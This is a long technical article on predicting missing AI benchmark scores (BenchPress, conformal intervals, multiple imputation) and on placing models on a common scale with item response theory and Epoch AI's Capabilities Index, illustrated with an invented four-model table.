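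The first factor in BenchPress tracks general capability. The second separates long-context and coding tests from agentic search and competition mathematics. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than GPT-5.5.

### How accurate the predictions are

In their main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from everything else. They repeated this with different random choices, for about 20,000 predictions in all. They also gave GPT-5.5 the same task, showing it the model's remaining scores and the results of five similar models.

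| Predictor | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average score | about 10 |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, names shown | 3.5 |

BenchPress more than halves the error of the crudest method. Some regression methods were about as accurate, but they left between 14% and 40% of the hidden cells blank for lack of overlapping scores. GPT-5.5 did best when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, but all these scores were public, so it may have memorized some of them. 4.7 is the safer guide to its accuracy on scores that nobody has published.

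BenchPress also works on other people's data. On a table built from HELM, a set of benchmarks that Stanford researchers run themselves, its median error was 2.9 points. Predicting the middle score on each benchmark gave a median error of 4.1 points, so the gain was fairly modest. On Every Eval Ever, the median error was 2.9 points for BenchPress and 7.0 for predicting the middle score.

Predicted scores usually put two models in the right order. When BenchPress predicted one or both scores and the true gap is at least five points, the order is right 92.1% of the time. Including closer pairs lowers this to 83.8%. But on a typical benchmark, the predicted top tenth contains only 72% of the models that belong there, so an analyst shouldn't use predicted scores to decide which models were at the frontier.

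In another test, closer to real use, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to predict scores for 27 models released from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, a period that covers most of 2025. For each model, BenchPress could use only scores from models released earlier and one, five or ten of the model's own scores, picked at random. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

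The reported error of 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta understates how far off the predictions are, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores. If ten of them are known, the ten smallest errors are zeros and the median is the eleventh smallest. The reported figure is therefore the error of the best prediction in a typical run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores, so the zeros lower its median much less, and its reported error is 5.7 points.

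The typical model in this test has 34 scores. When one of them is known, the reported median error is close to the true median of the prediction errors. When five are known, it is at about the 43rd percentile of those errors, and when ten are known, it is at about the 30th. Most of the improvement from 9.2 to 4.8 is therefore real, but much of the improvement from 4.8 to 2.6 comes from the way the errors were counted.

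### Which predictions to distrust

BenchPress's percentage error varies about 40-fold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons and kept those that passed a strict significance threshold on two measures of error. Benchmarks are harder to predict when their scores are widely spread, when few models have scores on them, and when no other benchmark in the table tracks them closely. Models are harder to predict when they are weak, don't reason at length, have few known scores, or resemble no other model. Predictions for new models also get worse when the rest of the table is old.

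The earliest models in a long trend are weak by today's standards, do not reason at length, and have few recorded scores. BenchPress is therefore likely to be least accurate for these models, which have the most missing scores to predict.

Removing other benchmarks on the same subject was expected to matter, as was removing other models from the same developer, but neither made a statistically significant difference. The developer result came close on one measure, with a p-value of 0.011 against a threshold of 0.01. Ho and colleagues found that errors on photo location and coding did differ by developer, so prediction errors are still worth checking separately for each developer.

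BenchPress gives every prediction a 90% interval. A small neural network first estimates how large the error is likely to be, which gives a risk score *r*. Its inputs are the disagreement among other prediction methods about that cell and the amount of support in the table, such as the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark. The next step is to calibrate *r* on hidden scores, a procedure known as conformal prediction. Each actual error is divided by its *r*, and *q* is the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. The interval is then

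predicted score ± *q* × *r*.

These intervals are about 27 points wide, or 13 to 14 points on either side of the prediction. Successive models in the invented table are 20 to 23 points apart, so an error of that size equals more than half a year of progress. The risk score is still useful for sorting predictions. The 20% of predictions with the lowest risk had a median error of 1.8 points, so an evaluator can focus on running the tests for the high-risk cells.

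### Choosing a few tests to predict the rest

Knowing some of a model's scores makes predictions of its missing ones much more accurate, so an evaluator with a small budget has to choose carefully which tests to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their recommended sets one benchmark at a time, each time adding the one that most reduced the error on the remaining benchmarks. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 and the model's rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.9 points. A cheaper set, with an error of 4.5 points, consists of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026.

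Both figures come from the table the researchers used to choose the sets, so some of the advantage of these benchmarks may be luck. Known scores again count as zero errors. The researchers warn that the results are not estimates for new data and that anyone with a different table should repeat the selection.

Smola held out a tenth of the models at a time to keep choosing and scoring separate. His predictor needs only the correlations between benchmarks. It treats a model's standardized scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution and fills in each missing score with its expected value given the known scores.

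He recommends choosing the benchmarks with a method called facility location. For each benchmark in the table, the method takes the strongest positive correlation with any selected benchmark, and it keeps adding whichever benchmark most increases the sum of these correlations. An older approach, borrowed from the placement of physical sensors, looks for the most informative measurements. One version of it tends to pick benchmarks unlike all the others because they are the hardest to predict, but these are also useless for predicting the rest.

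Smola measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in the hidden scores that the predictions explain. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The results for sets of five were:

| Score table | Models | Benchmarks | Fill rate | *R*², facility location | *R*², random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
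| Text-embedding tasks | 263 | 56 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Nine leaderboards pooled | 118 | 114 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| BenchPress, early version | 83 | 49 | 34% | 0.05 | 0.12 |

On the early BenchPress table, no method of selecting benchmarks was significantly better than choosing at random. Smola explains that too few models in the table have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. He also tested his predictor's equivalent of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's selection rule. The estimated correlations implied an *R*² of 0.76 for the five benchmarks it chose, but the result on held-out models was −0.09.

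This is consistent with BenchPress's median errors of four or five points, because a few very large misses can greatly lower *R*² without changing the median, and both the predictor and the table were different. The result still suggests that the published five-benchmark sets will lose some of their advantage over random sets when evaluators use them on new models.

An evaluator can save more by choosing individual questions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models, each of which answered all 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. They fitted a form of item response theory to the answers from 55 models, used it to test the other ten, and repeated this with 20 random splits. After each answer, their program updates its estimate of the tested model's abilities, then picks the question that should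 most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions.

After 16 questions, the average error was below 7 percentage points on 112 tasks from which the model had answered no questions. After 128 questions, it was below 6. Some questions also use far more tokens than others, and when the program took this into account, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach an error of 7 points.

This could help with a closed model that is about to be retired, since 128 questions take little time to run. But the method needs other models' answers to the target tasks, so it can't predict scores on benchmarks that don't exist yet. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, and in a random split the ten test models are rarely all stronger than the other 55.

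### Models better than any seen before

The main objection to predicting scores for a trend concerns that last condition. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark from the model's answers to at most 50 questions.

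Prediction worked well when the new models were chosen at random. The best simple method drew questions at random and used earlier models' results to learn how answers to those questions relate to the full score. Its error was on average 37% smaller than the error from taking the plain average over the sampled questions. When the new models were instead the strongest ones and the methods could learn only from weaker models, most methods no longer beat the plain average.

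The invented table shows why. Suppose that in 2024 an analyst knows all of P's and Q's scores and wants to predict the Newest score of a future model that gets 88% on Middle, as S does. P scored 27% on Middle and 3% on Newest, and Q scored 50% and 8%. A straight line through the raw scores predicts 16%, while a straight line in logits predicts 41%, close to S's true score of 38%. But the logit prediction would be 50% if Q had scored 9% on Newest, and 31% if Q had scored 7%. On a 100-question test, one answer from a 2024 model would move the forecast for 2026 by about ten points.

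BenchPress's results on 27 new models look more encouraging, but its test was less demanding, because a new model need not be stronger than earlier ones and the 27 include small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. The errors also aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who predicted a benchmark's score from a sample of its own questions, whereas BenchPress predicts scores on some benchmarks from scores on others. With one known score, BenchPress's error was 14.0 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for GPT-5 nano. With five, the error for GPT-5 fell to 4.7.

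The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Prediction works when the table contains similar models or when the new model has several scores of its own, but it becomes unreliable when it extends old patterns to a stronger model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress is not meant to predict a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone. They recommend observational scaling laws for that task. This method, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published in 2024, derives a few capability measures from a fixed set of well-covered benchmarks and extrapolates from those measures.

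The direction of the errors matters as much to a trend as their size, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos report only the size. Errors that scatter evenly around zero mostly cancel, but consistently low predictions for the strongest models flatten the trend. In the invented table, underestimating S's average by 5 points would reduce the trend from 16 to 14.5 points a year.

Zhang and colleagues found one method, augmented inverse propensity weighting, that modestly outperformed the plain average even for stronger models. It predicts the results on all the questions, measures the average prediction error on the questions the model has answered, and corrects the overall score by that amount. An analyst can apply the same idea to a score table by running a random sample of the missing tests and shifting the other predictions by the average error in that sample. For a trend, it makes sense to do this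 separately for old and new models.

### Hidden scores and scores nobody took

All of these accuracy figures come from predicting already-recorded scores. But the missing scores that an analyst wants to fill in belong mostly to less popular models and benchmarks, which have fewer other scores to predict from.

The truly empty cells are also further from the known scores. In the invented table, the recorded cells form a diagonal band from P on Easy to S on Newest. Hiding one of them, such as R on Hard, leaves recorded scores close by on either side. The truly empty cells lie outside the band, and the furthest from it, P on Newest and S on Easy, are in the corners. Random hiding therefore tests predictions that are closer to known scores than those needed to fill the table. A fairer test would hide whole blocks, such as every score on an old benchmark for models released after a certain date.

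Hiding known scores and predicting them cannot test for selective reporting, however they are chosen, because the results that developers withheld are not in the data. Smola says his correlation estimates assume that scores are missing at random, which he calls unlikely because a model's age, provider and popularity all affect which benchmarks it has results for. Recording age and popularity can help account for their effects, but only running the tests would reveal the withheld scores.

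### Multiple imputation

Treating predicted scores as data makes the trend line's confidence interval too narrow, even if the predictions are unbiased. Predictions follow the pattern the predictor has learned, without the scatter of real scores, so the trend line fits better than it should. In a table with a 23% fill rate, more than three-quarters of the values would be predictions.

Multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin developed, deals with this by filling the table several times with different plausible values. For each copy, the analyst refits the predictor to a random resample of the data and adds a random error of realistic size to every prediction. The analyst then fits the trend to each completed table and combines the results. The final slope is the average of the slopes, and its variance is

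*T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*

where *m* is the number of completed tables, *W* is the average of the squared standard errors from the separate fits, and *B* is the variance of the slopes between tables.

Suppose five completed tables give slopes of 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18 points a year, each with a standard error of 1.5. The average slope is 16, *W* is 2.25 and *B* is 2.5, so *T* is 2.25 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 5.25. The combined standard error is the square root of *T*, about 2.3, compared with the 1.5 that an analyst would have reported after filling the table only once.

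The random errors in a model's predicted scores should be correlated. If S is better than predicted on Easy, it is probably better than predicted on Middle too. Independent errors would largely cancel in S's average, so the slopes would agree too closely. Resampling the data produces part of this correlation, and the analyst can add the rest by giving each model a random error that all its predicted scores share.

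BenchPress runs ten times on the same scores, changing only the starting values, and averages the results into one table. These runs are therefore not multiple imputations. Each of its 90% intervals applies to a single cell, so the intervals don't show how errors in different cells are correlated.

A newer tool, a neural network called MatrixFormer, produces a full range of possible values for each missing cell. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. They trained it on more than a million artificial tables with gaps, and it fills a new table without further training. When it predicted benchmark scores from 15 selected benchmarks, it beat a standard regression method on the early BenchPress table and the pooled leaderboards, but did worse on MMLU subjects and text-embedding tasks. An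 analyst could draw imputations from the ranges it produces, but Saha and colleagues leave evaluating those ranges to future work.

Multiple imputation accounts for the uncertainty that the predictor can estimate, but it doesn't correct a bias shared by all the completed tables. If developers have withheld their worst results, the imputed scores will be too high in every table, yet the trend slopes may still agree closely from one table to the next.

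## Placing models on one scale with item response theory

The remaining option is to leave the missing scores blank and compare models using only the scores that exist. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, does this by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

### The formula

Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI use the same formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

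The function σ, which METR's time horizon formula also uses, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the expected score changes as capability moves away from the benchmark's difficulty. METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people, but here both difficulty and capability have to come from the AI models' scores.

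Turned round, the formula gives a model's capability from one score:

capability = difficulty + logit(score) / slope

If every benchmark in the invented table has a slope of 0.1, dividing the logit of a model's score by 0.1 gives the model's distance in points from the benchmark's difficulty. P's 62% on Easy puts it 5 points above Easy's difficulty, and Q's 82% puts it 15 points above. Q is therefore 10 points more capable than P, whatever Easy's difficulty is. Middle gives the same 10-point gap, since P's 27% puts it 10 points below Middle's difficulty and Q's 50% puts it level.

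P and S have no benchmark in common, but Q and S both have scores on Hard. Q's score of 27% puts it 10 points below Hard's difficulty on the shared scale, and S's 73% puts it 10 points above. S is therefore 20 points ahead of Q and, because Q is 10 points ahead of P, 30 points ahead of P. Comparing Q and S through R gives the same 20-point gap, since R is 10 points ahead of Q on Middle and S is 10 points ahead of R on Hard.

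If P's capability is set at 100, Q is at 110, R at 120 and S at 130. The difficulties are 95 for Easy, 110 for Middle, 120 for Hard and 135 for Newest. These eight numbers reproduce the ten recorded scores and the six missing ones to the nearest point. R trailed Q in the plain averages but is 10 points ahead on this scale.

Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale:

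| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A score of 39% on WeirdML has a logit of −0.45. Dividing that by the benchmark's slope of 0.08 gives about −5.6, which puts the model's capability at about 140. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI has a logit of 0.94, and dividing by that benchmark's slope of 0.21 gives 4.5, which puts the model at about 150. Assuming a slope of 0.1 for both benchmarks would put the two models at 141 and 155, widening the gap between them from 10 points to 14.

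### Linking benchmarks together

Exam boards have long had to compare students from different years who took different exams. One solution is to repeat a few of last year's questions, called anchors, in this year's exam. If this year's students do better on the anchors, they are probably stronger, and the board can allow for that when it estimates how hard the new questions are.

In a score table, the links are models with scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI uses these models to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. Without such links the comparison fails, although the software may still produce estimates. Suppose nobody had run Q on Hard or R on Middle. P and Q would have scores only on Easy and Middle, R and S would have scores only on Hard and Newest, and nothing would connect the two pairs. A fit that pulls all its estimates toward zero would center each pair at zero, so P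 would come out about level with R, and Q about level with S.

Even in a fully linked table, the scores determine only relative positions. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. The analyst has to fix the shift and the scale by convention, or two fits to slightly different data can't be compared.

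Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to one benchmark by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart. Ho and colleagues place these models at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points.

An error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the estimated ability of every model scored mainly on that benchmark. Suppose a fit puts Newest's difficulty at 140 instead of 135. A 2027 model whose only score is 62% on Newest then gets an ability estimate of 145 instead of 140, as does any other model with only that score. S also has a score on Hard, so its estimate moves only about half as far. P and Q have no score on Newest, so their estimates barely move.

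Chance errors also build up along a chain of links. If each benchmark in the invented table had 100 questions, the standard error would be about 2 points for the gap between P and Q, averaged over Easy and Middle, and about 3 points for the gap between Q and S on Hard. The 30-point gap between P and S, estimated through Q, would therefore have a standard error of about 4 points, even if the slopes were known exactly.

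### What a point means

Epoch AI says that differences between ECI values are meaningful, but a single value by itself is not. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100.

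The spacing of models on the scale is a convention set by the logistic function σ, which makes equal steps on the scale equal steps in log-odds on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues replaced σ with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the predictions were about equally accurate, so the scores give little reason to prefer one spacing to the other. The order of the models depends much less on this choice.

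The points are easier to interpret when compared with another measure. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checking it on the rest. They report an *R*² of 0.85. The line implies that time horizons double with every 0.19 units of estimated capability, or about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the 5-point rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

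### Fitting the formula by least squares

The fit of Ho and colleagues has four steps:

1. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Calculate the expected score for each of the 1,324 filled cells.
3. Adjust the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to reduce the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on large values.
4. Repeat until the total stops falling, which usually takes a few seconds.

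The regularization penalty has a strength of 0.1. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every benchmark would have an infinite estimated capability, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. The penalty matters most for models with few scores, which is one reason to require results on at least four benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues relaxed that rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had implausibly high or low ones.

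The fit has 253 free parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two values fixed by the anchor), with about five scores per parameter. The expected scores match the recorded ones fairly well, with an average *R*² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model predicts new scores, because they are calculated on the same scores used to fit it. In a held-out test that hid a tenth of the scores at a time, the mean squared error was 0.0098, equivalent to a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

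Least squares gives one best value for each capability but no natural measure of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues set their error bars by moving each capability away from its best value until the total error rose by 5%. The bars show which estimates are less tightly constrained by the data, but the 5% threshold is arbitrary and the bars have no stated probability of containing the true value.

### The present index

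*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, November 2026) describes a new way of fitting the ECI that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The formula is the same, but a Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best set. Epoch AI publishes each model's average capability over these sets, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

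The sets also allow direct comparisons between models. If one model is ahead of another in 95% of them, the estimated probability that it is more capable is 95%. This is more informative than checking whether two intervals overlap, because errors in a shared benchmark's difficulty often shift both models' estimates in the same direction.

The fit starts with equal probability across a wide range of capabilities and difficulties. It does not use release dates, developers or training compute. It estimates the typical slope and noise level across benchmarks, so a benchmark with few scores gets values close to the typical ones.

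Recorded scores scatter around the expected score, and the new fit describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. If *μ* is the expected score and *s* is the benchmark's own noise level, then

standard deviation = 2 × *s* × √(*μ* × (1 − *μ*)).

When *s* is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A noisy benchmark gets a large *s* and has less influence on the models' estimated capabilities.

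The beta distribution here can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI first moves such scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. Within two weeks of the change, Tim H (2026) criticized this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The choice of 99.9% can affect capability estimates. For example, on a benchmark with a slope and a noise level of 0.1, a score of 99.9%, taken alone, fits best with a capability 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty, but a score of 99.99% fits best at 49 points above. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

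The two anchor models have no uncertainty on the ECI scale, because Epoch AI shifts and stretches every set of plausible values to put them at 130 and 150. Any uncertainty about the gap between them appears in the other models' scores instead, and it grows with distance from the anchors. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. If new data widened the underlying gap between the anchors by 10%, that score would drop to 170, even if the model's own underlying estimate stayed the same.

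### Scores near the floor and ceiling

The ECI requires a model to have four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%. This excludes models whose capability the data can't determine precisely, which are often the weakest or strongest ones. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside the range.

Very weak models score near the floor on all but the easiest tests, and a score near the floor gives little information about a model's ability. For example, in a version of the index from before the Bayesian fit, Epoch AI listed 18 entries with FrontierMath scores of 2% or less, some of them different versions or settings of the same model. Their ECI values ranged from 127 to 137, a spread half as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

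Very strong models have the opposite problem. With a difficulty of 145.4, ARC-AGI gives expected scores between 10% and 90% only to models between about 135 and 156, and WeirdML only to those between about 118 and 173. For a model at 174, the expected scores are 99.8% and 91%, so neither would count toward the four. A new record-holder therefore needs results on four harder tests, and if evaluators have run only three, it stays out of the index. (In the invented table, no model would qualify even with all 16 scores on record, because each has one score outside the range.)

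*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the ECI to estimate how much precision is lost near a benchmark's ceiling. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4. These uncertainties are the typical scatter of the scores divided by the slope of the curve, which is about five times lower at 95% than at 50%. The calculation assumes that the scatter is the same at every score. If the scatter shrinks near the ceiling, as it does in the present ECI, precision would still fall, but the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4.

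### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve and give little information about where the steep part begins.

The invented table shows how those guesses can go wrong. Suppose Newest had come out in 2024 and only P and Q had taken it. P scored 3%, and their capabilities of 100 and 110 are known from other tests. Two scores are just enough to estimate a slope and a difficulty:

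| Q's score on Newest | Estimated slope | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.07 | 148 |
| 7% | 0.09 | 139 |
| 8% (its true score) | 0.10 | 134 |
| 9% | 0.12 | 130 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 127 |

On a 100-question test, two fewer correct answers raise the estimated difficulty by 14 points, while two more lower it by 6. Because of this asymmetry, the estimates are too high on average. The Bayesian fit reduces the problem by keeping the slope near typical values and giving such a benchmark a wide interval, but it can't replace the missing high scores.

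Bias in a test's estimated difficulty can carry over to the capability estimates of the first models that do well on it. If a fit gives Newest a difficulty of 148, a model that scores 50% on it gets a capability of 148 from that result, which is 13 points too high. The model's scores on other benchmarks will reveal the error if any of them are not near the ceiling. Running the new test on several mid-level models would reduce the bias more than adding another model that gets almost nothing right.

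### One capability for everything

The formula assumes that a single number describes each model. In support of this, Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. (Another passage in the same analysis reverses these two figures, probably by mistake.)

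Part of this agreement arises because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 model. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 and so correlate highly with other benchmarks that span a long period. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks could well disagree about the order of such similar models. Some pairs of benchmarks also have as few as five models in common. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore good support for comparing models from different years, but weaker support for ranking two models released in the same month.

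A specialized model's ECI value can understate its ability in some subjects. In Epoch AI's older table, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Mixtral 8x7B scored nearly the same on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (76% and 74%). Their ECI values are 109 and 118 because Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did worse on other benchmarks. Estimating a missing mathematics score from its ECI value would therefore give too low a result.

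### Whole benchmarks instead of questions

In education, IRT usually models individual questions. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models, using the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula with no slope, to estimate the difficulty of every question. A program can then choose questions to suit each new model, as in the method of Krumdick and colleagues.

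Item response theory gives almost the same results as average scores when every model answers the same questions. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, its ability estimates have a correlation of 0.99 with average scores and give the same ranking. The method becomes useful when models have answered different questions, because a right answer to a hard question then counts for more.

Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no public question-by-question results. This let them include many more tests over a longer period, but it also makes their estimates depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. For example, a score on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, counts as one data point in their fit, the same as a score on a far smaller test.

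Splitting a benchmark in two therefore doubles its weight. Suppose a model scores 50% on Middle, which implies a capability of 110, and 62% on Hard, which implies 125. The fit estimates its capability at about 117. If the compiler splits Hard into halves and records 62% on each, the estimate rises to about 120 without the model answering any new questions. In the Bayesian fit, the extra column also makes the interval too narrow, because the two halves share whatever made the model unusually good or bad at Hard. An analyst can reduce this problem by merging near-duplicate columns before fitting.

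### Missing scores and changing estimates

IRT ignores empty cells, which is safe only if the scores are missing at random. Suppose S had scored only 75% on Middle and its developer kept the result private. The hidden score implies a capability of 121, while the two public scores imply 130. The fit therefore gives 130, but it would have given 127 with all three scores.

The estimates all depend on each other, so new data can change an old model's estimated capability without anybody re-running the model. A new benchmark result changes the estimated difficulty of that benchmark, which changes the estimated capabilities of the models that took it, which in turn changes the estimated difficulties of the other benchmarks they took. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly for this reason, and says it may also revisit the two anchor models. An analyst who quotes an ECI value should record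 the date and not combine values from different versions of the index in one chart.

The same caution applies to other organizations' versions. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic runs its own version on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

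### Rating the questions in advance

ADeLe, short for "Annotated-Demand-Levels", avoids this dependence by fixing the difficulty of each question before any model is tested. It covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. An AI model rated each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and people checked a sample of the ratings. Each level on a scale has a written definition. On most knowledge scales, for example, level 3 is high-school knowledge and level 5 is graduate level or beyond.

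A model's ability on one scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, provided the questions don't require a higher level of any other skill. This measure has two advantages over the ECI. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' results, and each level describes something a reader can picture.

No question has a fixed rating above 5, and strong models have already passed that level, so their ability estimates are extrapolations. The questions are also limited to text and involve no tools. A failure can also count against the wrong ability. If a question is mainly about mathematics but also needs some chemistry, a model that is strong in mathematics but can't do the chemistry will get it wrong, and the failure will lower its estimated mathematics ability.

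ADeLe's main drawback for somebody with an incomplete table is that it needs each model's answers to the rated questions. The ECI can use a score that a developer published in 2023 for a model that no longer exists, but ADeLe can't unless somebody saved the model's answers. ADeLe's published results cover 21 models, none of them Claude models.

### A second capability

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for a second capability. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. He limited the data to benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores.

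The first component explains about half of the variation. All its weights are positive and of similar size, so it looks like general capability. Burnham compared the later components with those from random tables of the same shape, and only the second was larger than chance would produce, by a small margin. Its largest weights are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks | +0.42 |
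| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, which is why he called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. But the largest positive weights are on agentic tasks rather than on coding alone, and two of those tests require a model to read a screen, so "weaker vision" is too broad.

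Burnham had to fill the empty cells before the analysis, and used the average score of the five most similar models. A Claude model's nearest neighbors are probably often other Claude models, so this method could have made the family look more uniform than it is and strengthened the second component. Several Claude models did worse on GeoBench than their general capability predicted, which is separate evidence that at least some of the pattern is real.

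Other researchers have found different numbers of capabilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with another that year that found only one. The number depends on which models and benchmarks a study includes.

Burnham also asks why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Existing scores look much the same either way. But in the second case, if a developer stopped working on one skill, general capability would no longer predict the missing scores for that skill.

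Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that they keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using one subject's benchmarks. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model at 160. (The cybersecurity index also adds benchmarks that the general one lacks.)

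These indices are useful for finding a model's strengths, but less useful for telling whether the whole field is improving faster in one subject. If every new model gained more in mathematics than in other subjects, much of the extra gain would appear in the general fit as a steeper slope for the mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics index would then rise at about the same rate as the general one.

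### Four capabilities from a nearly empty table

Human scores make the assumption of one capability harder to defend. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and VPCT but close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can put people both above and below the same models. The September 2026 rebuild of the ECI therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker, human or AI:

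expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ − *d*)

Here the *a*s are the test-taker's abilities, the *w*s are the benchmark's positive weights for each ability, and *d* is its difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, because only the weighted sum matters.

An analyst who fits one capability has to fix only the shift and scale of the estimates, but fitting several also leaves the choice of axes open. For example, two different mixtures of "coding" and "mathematics" may explain a table of scores as well as the original pair does. Requiring positive weights rules out some mixtures, but this table is only about 6% full, and repeated runs on the same data produced different sets of axes.

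The researchers added two assumptions to get a single solution. The first is a strict ranking of some human groups. For example, an expert in a field must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability. This assumption alone still left two competing solutions. The second is a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before, with larger gains after longer gaps. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, which the researchers named Fluid Intelligence, Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities, and Legacy QA (question answering).

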